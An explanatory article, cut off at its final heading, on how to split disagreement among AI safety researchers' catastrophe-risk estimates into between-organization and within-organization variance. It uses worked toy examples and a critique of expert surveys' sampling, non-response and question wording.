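# Between-organization and within-organization variance in AI safety researchers' risk beliefs

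## What it means to split disagreement between and within organizations

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, disagree widely about how likely that harm is. Some of this disagreement is between organizations. For example, the average researcher at one institute may think a catastrophe much more likely than the average researcher at another does. The rest is between colleagues at the same organization. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, these two parts add up exactly to the total variance.

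Separating disagreement between organizations from disagreement within them matters because researchers change jobs. If people tend to move to employers who share their outlook, organizations grow further apart in opinion even though nobody has changed their mind. An observer who looks only at differences between organizations could then wrongly conclude that the field is polarizing.

### Where the researchers work, and what a risk belief is

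According to the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research*, technical AI safety researchers generally work at major AI companies, in academia or in independent nonprofits. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams alongside the people who build the models. The nonprofits include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, consist largely of professors and their students. Many people would also count the research staff of funders such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) and of government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, as AI safety researchers.

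A researcher's risk belief is the probability they assign to an AI-caused catastrophe, as a particular survey question defines it. The definition matters because "human extinction", "permanent loss of human control" and "a future drastically worse than it could have been" are different events, and one person can sensibly give each a different probability. In conversation, people call all of these probabilities "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the range with two well-known computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. These two estimates show little about how other researchers' beliefs are distributed, and nothing about whether beliefs differ by employer.

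### Mean and variance

If an organization has four researchers whose risk beliefs are 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, the mean is 40%, although none of them believes the risk is 40%.

Variance measures how far individual beliefs lie from the mean, by averaging the squared differences. Here the differences are −30, −10, +10 and +30 percentage points, their squares are 900, 100, 100 and 900, and the average of the squares is 500. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and it makes one person 30 points away count as much as nine people 10 points away. Because squared percentage points are hard to interpret, people often take the square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, which is about 22 points here. The split between and within organizations uses variances because the standard deviations of the two parts do not add up to the total standard deviation.

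### The law of total variance

Suppose now that a field contains several organizations. Each researcher's distance from the field-wide average has two pieces: the distance from the researcher to the average of his or her own organization, and the distance from that organization's average to the field's. The law of total variance says that after squaring and averaging, the pieces still add up:

total variance = between-organization variance + within-organization variance

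In symbols, let the field have $N$ people and a mean belief of $m$. Organization $j$ has $n_j$ people, a mean of $m_j$ and an internal variance of $v_j$. Then

$$\text{total variance} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(m_j - m)^2 + \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,v_j$$

The first sum is the between-organization variance, the spread of the organizations' averages around the field's average, with each organization weighted by its number of people. The second is the within-organization variance, the spread of individuals around their own organization's average, pooled over all organizations with the same weights. The identity appears in probability textbooks as $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$. Here $Y$ is a person's belief and $X$ is the person's organization.

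The law holds only because the $2ab$ terms in $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$ sum to zero within each organization. Every member of an organization has the same $b$, the distance from its average to the field's. The members' values of $a$, their distances from their organization's average, sum to zero, as deviations from a group's own average always do. The $2ab$ terms therefore sum to $2b$ times zero, which is zero.

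The between-organization share is the between-organization variance divided by the total variance. It runs from 0, when every organization has the same average belief, to 1, when everyone agrees with all of their colleagues. Statisticians often call the between-organization part "explained" variance, but affiliation explains beliefs only in the sense that knowing where someone works helps to guess what they think. A share of 0.8 could arise because employers shape their staff's opinions or because they attract people who already held them.

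Many statistics programs compute variance by dividing by one less than the number of observations, to correct for small samples. If a researcher applies this correction separately to the total, between and within variances, the two parts will no longer add up to the total. All three calculations need to divide by the full count.

### Eight people who trade places

Two organizations, A and B, each employ four people, whose risk beliefs are 10, 30, 50 and 70. The average belief is 40 in each organization and across the field, so the between-organization variance is 0 and the whole variance of 500 lies within the organizations.

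Then the person at A who believes 70 swaps jobs with the person at B who believes 10. Next, the person at A who believes 50 swaps with the person at B who believes 30. All eight people keep their beliefs.

| | Beliefs at A | Beliefs at B | Average at A | Average at B | Between | Within | Total | Between-organization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
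| After one trade | 10, 10, 30, 50 | 30, 50, 70, 70 | 25 | 55 | 225 | 275 | 500 | 0.45 |
| After two trades | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.80 |

In the last row, each organization's average is 20 points from the field's average of 40, so the between-organization variance is 20 squared, or 400. Everyone is 10 points from their own organization's average, so the within-organization variance is 10 squared, or 100.

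Trades do not change the total variance, because it depends only on the eight beliefs and a trade changes only affiliations. The same is true of the field's median, its highest and lowest values, and the fraction of people above 50%. Since the between and within parts sum to this fixed total, any increase in one means an equal decrease in the other. This also holds for one-way moves, although they change the sizes of the organizations and hence their weights.

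Sorting occurs when people move to, or stay in, organizations whose members think as they do, without changing their own beliefs. The trades involve only sorting. In practice, the gap between two organizations can also widen because people leave the field, organizations recruit selectively, or colleagues persuade one another. These processes can change the total variance too.

Economists have used the same arithmetic on pay for years. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the tax records of American employees, weighting each firm by its number of workers. Between 1981 and 2013, the variance of log earnings rose by 19 points, 13 between firms and 6 within them. Unlike in the eight-person example, the total variance grew. About two-thirds of the increase was between firms, but the between-firm share of all earnings inequality in a given year could differ.

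The split did not explain why pay had diverged between firms. The 2016 draft by Song and colleagues and the journal version, *Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2019), both give the two-thirds figure but explain it differently. The draft attributed nearly all of the between-firm rise to "segregation", meaning that well-paid people increasingly worked alongside other well-paid people. *Firming Up Inequality* attributes only about half of the change in who works where to segregation, and the other half to "sorting", which for economists means that high-wage workers increasingly join firms that pay everyone well. Sorting by belief is closer to what they call segregation.

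The eight-person example would not always hold for pay. Grusky (2020), in *A promising front in the war on inequality*, uses toy diagrams of workers moving between two firms. In one diagram, a firm pays all its employees a premium, so workers who join it earn more, and these moves can raise overall inequality. Total variance stays fixed only if each person's value stays the same when they move. A researcher's risk belief meets this condition unless new colleagues persuade the researcher to change it.

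The answer also depends on what counts as one organization. Song and colleagues defined firms by employers' tax ID numbers, which made Stanford University four firms because its bookstore and hospitals filed separately. A similar question arises in AI safety when, for example, a company's alignment and policy teams rarely meet. Dividing organizations into smaller units can raise the between-organization share or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If each organization in the last row of the table were split into two teams, each a pair with identical beliefs, the share would rise from 0.80 to 1.

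### The field's average, the gap between organizations and the spread of individuals

People who talk about "what AI safety researchers think" often conflate three separate quantities: the field's average, the gap between organizations and the total variance among individuals. The two trades changed the gap from 0 to 40 points while the average stayed at 40 and the total variance at 500. If all eight people became 10 points more worried, the average would rise to 50 and the other two quantities would not change. The total variance can also change alone. If everyone at A believed exactly 20 and everyone at B exactly 60, the average and the gap would match the last row of the table, but the total variance would be 400.

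Survey headlines usually give an average or a median, and readers need to know how much that number depends on who answered. In the eight-person field before the trades, respondents' affiliations hardly matter, because both organizations average 40 and any weighting of the two gives 40. After the trades, a survey that draws half of its answers from each organization still reports 40, but one that draws a quarter from A and three quarters from B reports 50. That 10-point rise is a composition effect, a change in an average caused only by a change in how much each group counts. Sorting doesn't change the average of a survey that reaches everyone, but it makes the average of any other survey more sensitive to the share of answers from each organization.

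Averages for single organizations can also mislead because they change when people move between organizations. If one of B's two people at 50 in the last row of the table moves to A, A's average rises from 20 to 26, because the newcomer is more worried than the people already there. B's average rises from 60 to about 63, because it has lost one of its less worried members. Someone tracking both organizations would see average concern rise at each, although the field's average is still 40.

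The gap between organizations matters most to a person who infers the field's opinion from one office. Before the trades, each office had the same mix of beliefs as the field. Afterwards, a researcher at A hears only beliefs of 10 and 30, though half the field is at 50 or above. She will underestimate both the field's average and its disagreement, since the standard deviation is 10 points in her office and 22 in the field. Grusky suspects that, similarly, workplaces that separate high earners from low earners narrow people's networks, which may be part of why workers often underestimate inequality. He calls the idea speculative, and it would need its own test among researchers.

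The spread of beliefs within an organization matters whenever someone treats the organization as having a single view. Suppose the beliefs at A were 0, 0, 40 and 40, and those at B were 40, 40, 80 and 80. The averages would again be 20 and 60, but half of A's staff would agree exactly with half of B's. A journalist who phoned one person at each could find a gap of 80 points or none. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found little consensus between or within professional groups on when, if ever, to build artificial general intelligence. He compared professions rather than employers, and only about a tenth of his respondents were safety researchers, so his survey doesn't show how much colleagues at the same safety organization differ.

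## Deciding who counts as the field

Averages and variances depend on whose beliefs are included, so a researcher has to decide who belongs to the field before calculating either. The people who answer a survey can still differ from the people the researcher wants to describe. Coverage error occurs when the sampling frame, the list or channel used to invite people, leaves out part of the field or includes outsiders. Non-response occurs when invited people don't answer. Either problem can change the field's average and the share of variance that lies between organizations, because a survey may miss a whole organization or only the less worried people inside one.

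### From a definition to a set of answers

A study first needs a written rule for who counts as the field, precise enough that two people applying it separately would classify anyone the same way. One such rule is "everyone who spent at least half of their paid working time in September 2026 on reducing the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe." "The AI safety community" is too vague. The rule should refer to people's work, not their opinions. If only people who consider the danger serious can qualify, the definition removes the lowest beliefs, which raises the average and usually shrinks the variance. Relying on the label "AI safety" can have the same effect, because people who study the present-day harms of AI and doubt that human-level systems are near often call themselves AI ethicists. When the rule doesn't match the group a study claims to describe, the mismatch usually shows in the headline,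 which might say "AI experts" when the study covered only people who published at certain conferences.

The next step is to list the organizations where such people work. New groups, groups abroad and company teams without a public web page are easy to miss. Two people can estimate how many are missing by compiling separate lists and comparing them. Suppose one finds 40 organizations on job boards, the other finds 30 in the author lists of safety workshops, and 20 appear on both lists. The workshop list then contains half of the organizations on the job-board list. If it also contains half of all organizations, there are 60 in total, and 10 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because well-known organizations tend to end up on every list. Respondents later reveal gaps when they write in employers that nobody had listed.

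The researcher then chooses a sampling frame. Staff directories, author lists, mailing lists and event registrations each reach a different part of the field. Some researchers pick experts individually, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) did for the 339-member panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. To find coverage errors, the researcher can compare the number of people from each organization in the frame with that organization's headcount. Reweighting can later correct for uneven coverage, but it can't correct for the absence of an organization that has nobody in the frame.

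The researcher should record the recipient, sender, channel and date of every invitation, and give each recipient a personal link. If colleagues forward a shared link, the researcher can't tell how many people saw it and so can't calculate a response rate. A typical sign of forwarding is a burst of answers from one organization within a few hours. Friends who forward surveys to each other may also think alike. Personal contacts can still reach people whom no public list covers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published 12 of them. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One of them,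 Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. The interviews show that some laboratory staff hold such views, but not how many.

Once answers arrive, the researcher should count them separately for each organization. The error that non-response causes in an average follows a simple formula. If a share $r$ of the people invited answer, then

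$$\text{respondents' mean} - \text{mean of everyone invited} = (1 - r)\times(\text{respondents' mean} - \text{non-respondents' mean})$$

If respondents are on average 10 points more worried than non-respondents, a survey overstates the field's average worry by 2 points at an 80% response rate and by 9 points at a 10% response rate. A low response rate doesn't bias the average if the two groups are equally worried, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether they are. Sometimes people respond for reasons that have little to do with the topic. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that the sample leaned towards sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money.

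Uneven non-response can also make organizations appear to differ when they don't. In the eight-person field before the trades, A and B each had people at 10, 30, 50 and 70, so the between-organization share was 0. If everyone at B answers but only the people at 50 and 70 at A do, the survey shows an average of 60 at A and 40 at B, and a between-organization share of about 0.20. The warning sign is the difference in response rates, 50% at A and 100% at B, which a researcher who counted only the six answers would miss.

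The last item to record is each person's affiliation on the date of the answer. The invitation list is the safest source. A researcher can also ask respondents directly, as Rob Bensinger did in his 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, but someone at a six-person organization may leave the question blank because they fear colleagues will recognize their answer. If most of the blanks come from small organizations, or from people who disagree with their employer, the split into between-organization and within-organization variance will omit the people who matter most to it. Comparing the beliefs of those who left the question blank with everyone else's gives some idea of how much the omissions distort the result.

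### Inviting the guests of one meeting

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and nine people gave 70% or more.

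Each of the 59 respondents had been invited to the meeting, accepted the invitation, answered the survey and consented to publication. The organizers acknowledged that the consent step adds its own bias. They did not publish how many people remained at each earlier step, so an outsider cannot calculate a response rate. They also did not publish affiliations with the answers, so nobody can split the 24-point standard deviation into between-organization and within-organization parts.

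The survey started an argument about whom it represented. One critic wrote that the organizers had selected heavily for one outlook, which he associated with effective altruism and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also objected that the organizers had invited people who partly agreed with each other, given them memos by central figures to read, then polled them and presented the result as what the leaders of the field think.

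An organizer conceded that the event, which was about existential risk, had selected attendees for their outlook, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organizer said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, that many attendees had considered these questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading anything, though the organizer lacked full data on this last point. Dating each answer would let researchers compare people who responded before the memos went out with those who responded after.

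A second critic named five groups that care about existential risk and don't fit the outlook in question: people around MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning, people who study risks from many interacting AI systems and from society's institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The second critic's main complaint was that a meeting of this size averages the views of a few real leaders with those of many people who are not leaders. He would rather know whether the organizers had invited the sharpest dissenters from each group.

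Inviting the sharpest dissenters would probably make a better debate, but a survey of them would exaggerate the field's disagreement because they would be chosen for disagreeing. The 30% is also hard to use in an analysis because it is a guess about ideas, not a count of people. If the target population is everyone who works on AI safety, it would be useful to know how many people attended from each organization and how many work there. The organizers could publish these numbers without revealing anyone's answer.

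### Writing to published authors

A researcher who samples from an author list does not have to rely on friendships or invitations. Field sampled this way for most of his 2025 survey. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was also a fellow. Most of his safety researchers came from that fellowship.

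Field sorted respondents into academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The safety researchers differed from the other two groups on most of them. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. For the claim that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order. Safety researchers also agreed more that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (3.57, compared with 2.40 and 2.29). But the three groups gave similar answers on whether safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and industry professionals rejected that claim most strongly.

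These averages come from very few safety researchers. Field gives the categories as 66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1% of respondents, the last being "other". No whole number of people out of 111 makes 66.3%, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86 reproduce all four percentages. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of seven. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. Most of them also came through one fellowship, so Field's data cannot be used to distinguish the views of safety researchers from those of the fellowship's participants.

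AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has used author lists on a far larger scale since 2016. For the 2023 wave of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six AI venues, up from two in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 paper on that wave, has 2,778 respondents. The median answer for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

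About 15% of the people invited to the *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) took part, and a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened it. Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were among the least concerned. The people who dropped out were therefore too few to change the median, but we don't know what the 85% who never started would have said.

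Grace thinks safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but that there were few of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. People who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that safety researchers had little effect on the median, but they may have raised the mean. If the 10.3% gave 50% on average, the mean without them would be about 12% instead of 16.2%.

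Some people also refuse because of their opinions. In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as its use in campaigns to slow AI down. Grace concludes that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse over opinion, though she considers this unlikely, and that the effect would be small. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents had refused for such reasons and would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to 14.8%. However, no check on respondents alone can confirm that the other non-respondents resemble them. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

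Among the people AI Impacts could look up, uneven participation skewed the results in both directions. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the authors. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation made the field look less worried than it was.

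AI Impacts collected the next wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to authors who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people answered. AI Impacts then checked for people it had invited by mistake and removed them, which left 1,580. This corrected a large coverage error, since nearly a quarter of the answers had come from outside the intended population.

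Answers to the general extinction question had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Of the 1,489 respondents across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what appears to be the same wave. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by about 2 points. Medians can jump like this when many people choose round numbers. Since 51% gave at least 10%, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps back at 5%, if slightly fewer people had done so.

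Neither wave describes AI safety researchers, who were a small minority of the authors. The sampling frame is also getting worse at reaching some of them. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. In 2023, AI Impacts compared industry with academia and found a median of at least 5% in both. That result is consistent with two medians of 5% or with medians of 5% and 15%, so it provides little information about the gap between the two groups.

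### Why the headline numbers are not comparable

The averages from these surveys can differ for reasons other than who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience of an event at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before the event began. That mean was 34 points above AI Impacts' own, and the paper gives several likely causes: the audience had chosen to come, it was a different population, the question had an added remark about "unimpeded" development, respondents picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed.

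| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 wave | Authors at six AI venues | AI as the cause, no deadline | October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 wave | Authors at the same six venues | AI as the cause, no deadline | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit on Existential Security | Invited leaders who consented to publication | Any cause, before 2100 | February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
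| Harvard event | Audience members | AI as the cause, "unimpeded" development | More than two years after the 2023 wave | 40–60% range | 50.5% |

The Summit's mean is about 16 points above the 2024 wave's. Part of this gap could come from the wording, because the Summit question did not name AI as the cause. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization, so the answers are not all beliefs about AI risk. Counting every cause can only raise an answer, though the 2100 deadline can only lower it.

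The date of each survey also matters. The mean rose by about 2 points in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 waves, and the Summit survey came another fourteen months later. If the conference authors had moved by 2 points again, 14 points of the gap would remain, but that assumption is uncertain because AI systems improved a great deal in that time. Changes to the wording made little difference in AI Impacts' 2023 wave, which randomly assigned three versions of the question, one with a limit of 100 years. Every version had a median of 5% or 10%. So the choice of people probably explains most of the gap. The lower ends of the distributions also support this, since at least a quarter of the conference authors gave 1% or less, while none of the 59 people at the Summit went below 5%.

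To measure the effect of population directly, a researcher would have to ask two groups the same question in the same month. Comparing organizations requires the same thing, because if one institute's staff answered in 2023 and another's in 2026, the difference between their averages would also reflect three years of news.

### People who fit no single organization

Field's categories overlap. Respondents described their current work by choosing among "academic researcher", "industry engineer or researcher" and "AI safety researcher or professional". A safety researcher at Google DeepMind could truthfully choose industry or safety, and a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI could choose academia or safety. A survey therefore needs separate questions about what people work on and who employs them.

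Some people have two employers. In the eight-person field after both trades, A has beliefs of 10, 10, 30 and 30, B has 50, 50, 70 and 70, and the between-organization share is 0.80. If one of the people at 50 also has a post at A, assigning that person to A alone lowers the share to 0.65, while counting them as half a member of each organization lowers it to 0.71. Both methods keep the total variance at 500. Counting the person as a full member of both organizations counts one belief twice, which lowers the total variance to 454 and raises the field's average from 40 to 41. Assigning people to the employer that takes most of their time is simple, and half-memberships make a good check. If the two methods give very different shares, the result depends on a few people.

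Independent researchers cause a bigger problem. Suppose everyone at B had become independent before the trades. Treating the four as one group would keep the between-organization share at 0, but treating each as an organization of one would raise it to 0.5, although nobody had changed their mind. A person who works alone has no colleagues to disagree with, so their entire distance from the field's average counts as disagreement between organizations. Putting all independents in one group has the opposite fault, since it treats people who may never have met as colleagues. It is better to include independents in the field's average and total variance, leave them out of the split between and within organizations, and report how many there are.

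Fellows usually stay for months, and many keep a position elsewhere. Field's paper lists the Cambridge fellowship as his affiliation and gives a University of Louisville email address. Counting fellows as staff makes sense for a survey of the mix of opinion in an office at one moment. But in a panel, which follows the same people over time, it would record two changes of employer for everyone who completes a fellowship and returns to their home institution, and these could look like sorting. Recording the fellowship separately from the home institution avoids this.

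Safety staff at a large company can count as members of the whole company or of their own team. Splitting a company into teams never lowers the between-organization share of variance, so a researcher who chooses the unit after seeing the answers can influence the result. Recording both company and team lets researchers calculate the share at each level, but they should decide which will be the main result before anyone opens the data.

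## Asking about risk so that organizations can be compared

Survey answers are not quite the same as beliefs. Someone who thinks the risk is around 30% might type 20 one week and 40 the next without having learned anything new. This is measurement noise, variation in answers that does not reflect a difference in belief, and it makes affiliation look less important than it is. Errors that colleagues share can make it look more important.

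### Noise in individual answers

Suppose that each answer equals the person's belief plus a random error, and that one person's error is unrelated to anyone else's. In a large organization the errors nearly cancel, so its average stays about right, but the individual answers spread further around that average. Noise therefore adds to the within-organization variance. If $B$ is the true between-organization variance, $W$ is the true within-organization variance and noise is the variance of the errors, then

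$$\text{observed share} = \frac{B}{B + W + \text{noise}}$$

If $B$ is 100 and $W$ is 300, the true share is 100/400, or 25%. Noise with a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, lowers the measured share to 100/600, or about 17%.

Errors cancel less well in small organizations. In a team of four, a quarter of the noise, or 50 in this example, stays in the team's average and looks like a difference between organizations. The intraclass correlation corrects for such chance differences, but it leaves the rest of the noise in the denominator, so it would still give about 17%.

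Rounding is one source of error. Clements's *Surveys of Professionals* reviews research on how economic forecasters round their answers. Rounding to the nearest 10 points changes an answer by at most 5 and adds only about 8 to the variance, while rounding to the nearest 25 adds about 52.

### Asking the same people twice

A researcher can measure noise by asking the same people the same question again a few weeks later. If nobody has changed their mind, a person's two answers differ only because each contains some error. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the differences is twice the noise variance in a single answer.

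For example, suppose four people first answer 10, 40, 50 and 80, and later 30, 20, 70 and 60. The differences are +20, −20, +20 and −20. Their variance is 400, and half of that, 200, is noise. Subtracting 200 from an observed within-organization variance of 500 gives 300, which restores the true share of 25%. A real estimate needs far more than four people, but not everyone has to answer twice. Asking a random subsample of 100 people twice would usually give an estimate within about 30% of the true noise.

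If the second round comes two days after the first, people remember their answers, which makes the noise look too small. If it comes a year later, many have changed their minds, which makes the noise look too large. If news has made everyone 5 points more worried, the researcher can remove that shift by measuring each difference from the average difference. A third round helps with changes that vary from person to person, because real changes accumulate over time and noise does not. Suppose the differences between the first and second rounds have a variance of 450, and those between the first and third have a variance of 500. The second interval added 50 of real change. If the rounds are evenly spaced and beliefs drift at a steady rate, the first interval also added 50, which leaves 400, or twice the noise variance of a single answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario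 Analysis* (2026) recommends repeated questioning of one panel for the same purpose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of roughly monthly surveys, has repeated one question about AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions, answered in both 2025 and 2026. About 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

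If these changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The noise is probably smaller than that, because some people had changed their minds over the nine months. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

### When colleagues read a question the same way

Asking people the same question twice can't reveal an error they make both times, and colleagues may all make the same error. Surveys often ask about "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". Some people might count only a violent seizure of power as disempowerment, while others include a comfortable future in which humans have gradually handed over every important decision to AI. People who work together discuss such terms and read the same essays, so colleagues in an organization can come to share one interpretation.

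Suppose everyone at two equally large organizations gives 20% to extinction and another 20% to a comfortable future without human control. If A's staff think a question about AI risk covers only extinction and B's staff think it covers both outcomes, their average answers will be 20% and 40%. The between-organization variance is then 100 squared percentage points, although nobody disagrees about the future. Adding respondents doesn't help, because people at the same organization interpret the question the same way, so the difference doesn't average out. Different interpretations can also hide a real disagreement. If A's staff gave 40% to extinction and B's staff still gave 20% to each outcome, both organizations would report 40%.

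Respondents' remarks show how differently they can read the same question. The attendee of the 2026 Summit who counted indirect effects such as nuclear war is one example. LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues found that people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of research, while people with low forecasts tended to read the phrase more strictly. One of the latter pointed out that AI had to contribute something humans probably couldn't have produced without it. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% for 2040 and a quarter gave more than 81%, but nobody knows how much of that range comes from the wording.

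Even careful forecasters can misread a question. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The forum writer titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a forecast about a panel differs from a forecast about the world. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. This person should put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at 36%. The percentage of panelists who choose it, which LEAP asked about, is a third quantity. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question.

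The institute corrected the report but defended questions about the panel, arguing that researchers can check the answers in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts this but would also ask for each person's own probability. Comparing organizations requires that extra question, because if one organization's staff trust the panel and another's don't, their answers about the panel will differ even when their beliefs match.

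A researcher can reduce differences in how respondents interpret the question by asking about extinction and loss of control separately, and by asking people afterwards which outcomes they counted. The researcher can also randomly assign respondents within each organization to one of two wordings. If the average answers at organizations A and B differ by 20 percentage points under one wording and by 2 under the other, most of the 20-point gap is due to wording. Anchoring, the pull of a number or scenario that respondents have just read, matters less if it shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, because the variances between and within organizations then stay the same.

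### When an employer makes an answer costly

Some people may hesitate to state what they believe. A safety researcher at an AI company might fear that an answer of 60% will reach a journalist or a manager. Someone at a nonprofit that campaigns against AI development might find it awkward to answer 2%.

Suppose the average belief is 40% at a company and 60% at a nonprofit of the same size. If the company's staff all understate their beliefs by 10 points, the reported gap grows from 20 points to 30, and the between-organization variance rises from 100 to 225. If the company's staff were more worried than the nonprofit's, the same understatement would shrink the gap.

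Pressure can also make colleagues seem to agree more than they do. If each person shifts their answer halfway towards the organization's average, the within-organization variance falls to a quarter of its true value. With $B$ at 100 and $W$ at 300, the observed between-organization share of variance would rise from 25% to 57%.

There is little evidence on how strong this pressure is at AI organizations. Murphy and colleagues report that people at leading AI labs made up 18% of those LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded. Fear of exposure could explain the difference, but so could a lack of time, or salaries high enough to make LEAP's $2,000 a year unattractive.

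Anonymity should help in comparing organizations. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news article, describes a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to the article, the method limits pressure to conform. The first-round ratings are better than the final ones for splitting variance between and within organizations, because participants have influenced one another by the final round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently the paper on the same study, gives an organization type for 227 of its 272 experts. Only nine of them worked for frontier AI companies, which is too few to compare those companies, even with anonymous ratings.

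Researchers could measure the pressure directly by sending a random half of each organization's staff a personal link and the other half a link that records only the employer. If answers at one company are higher in the anonymous half, its staff are probably understating their beliefs when someone can identify them. The comparison needs many respondents, because with 20 people in each half and a standard deviation of 22 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points.

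LEAP also pays respondents for accuracy, under a rule that gives them the highest expected reward when they report what they believe. This works for questions that can be settled within a few years, but it can't reward honest answers about extinction because nobody would be alive to be paid. A commenter on titotal's post mentions asking respondents what other people think, which they may find easier to answer truthfully than a question about themselves. A survey could ask employees what their colleagues would say anonymously, but this would measure perceptions of colleagues' beliefs and couldn't replace asking employees about their own.

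### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

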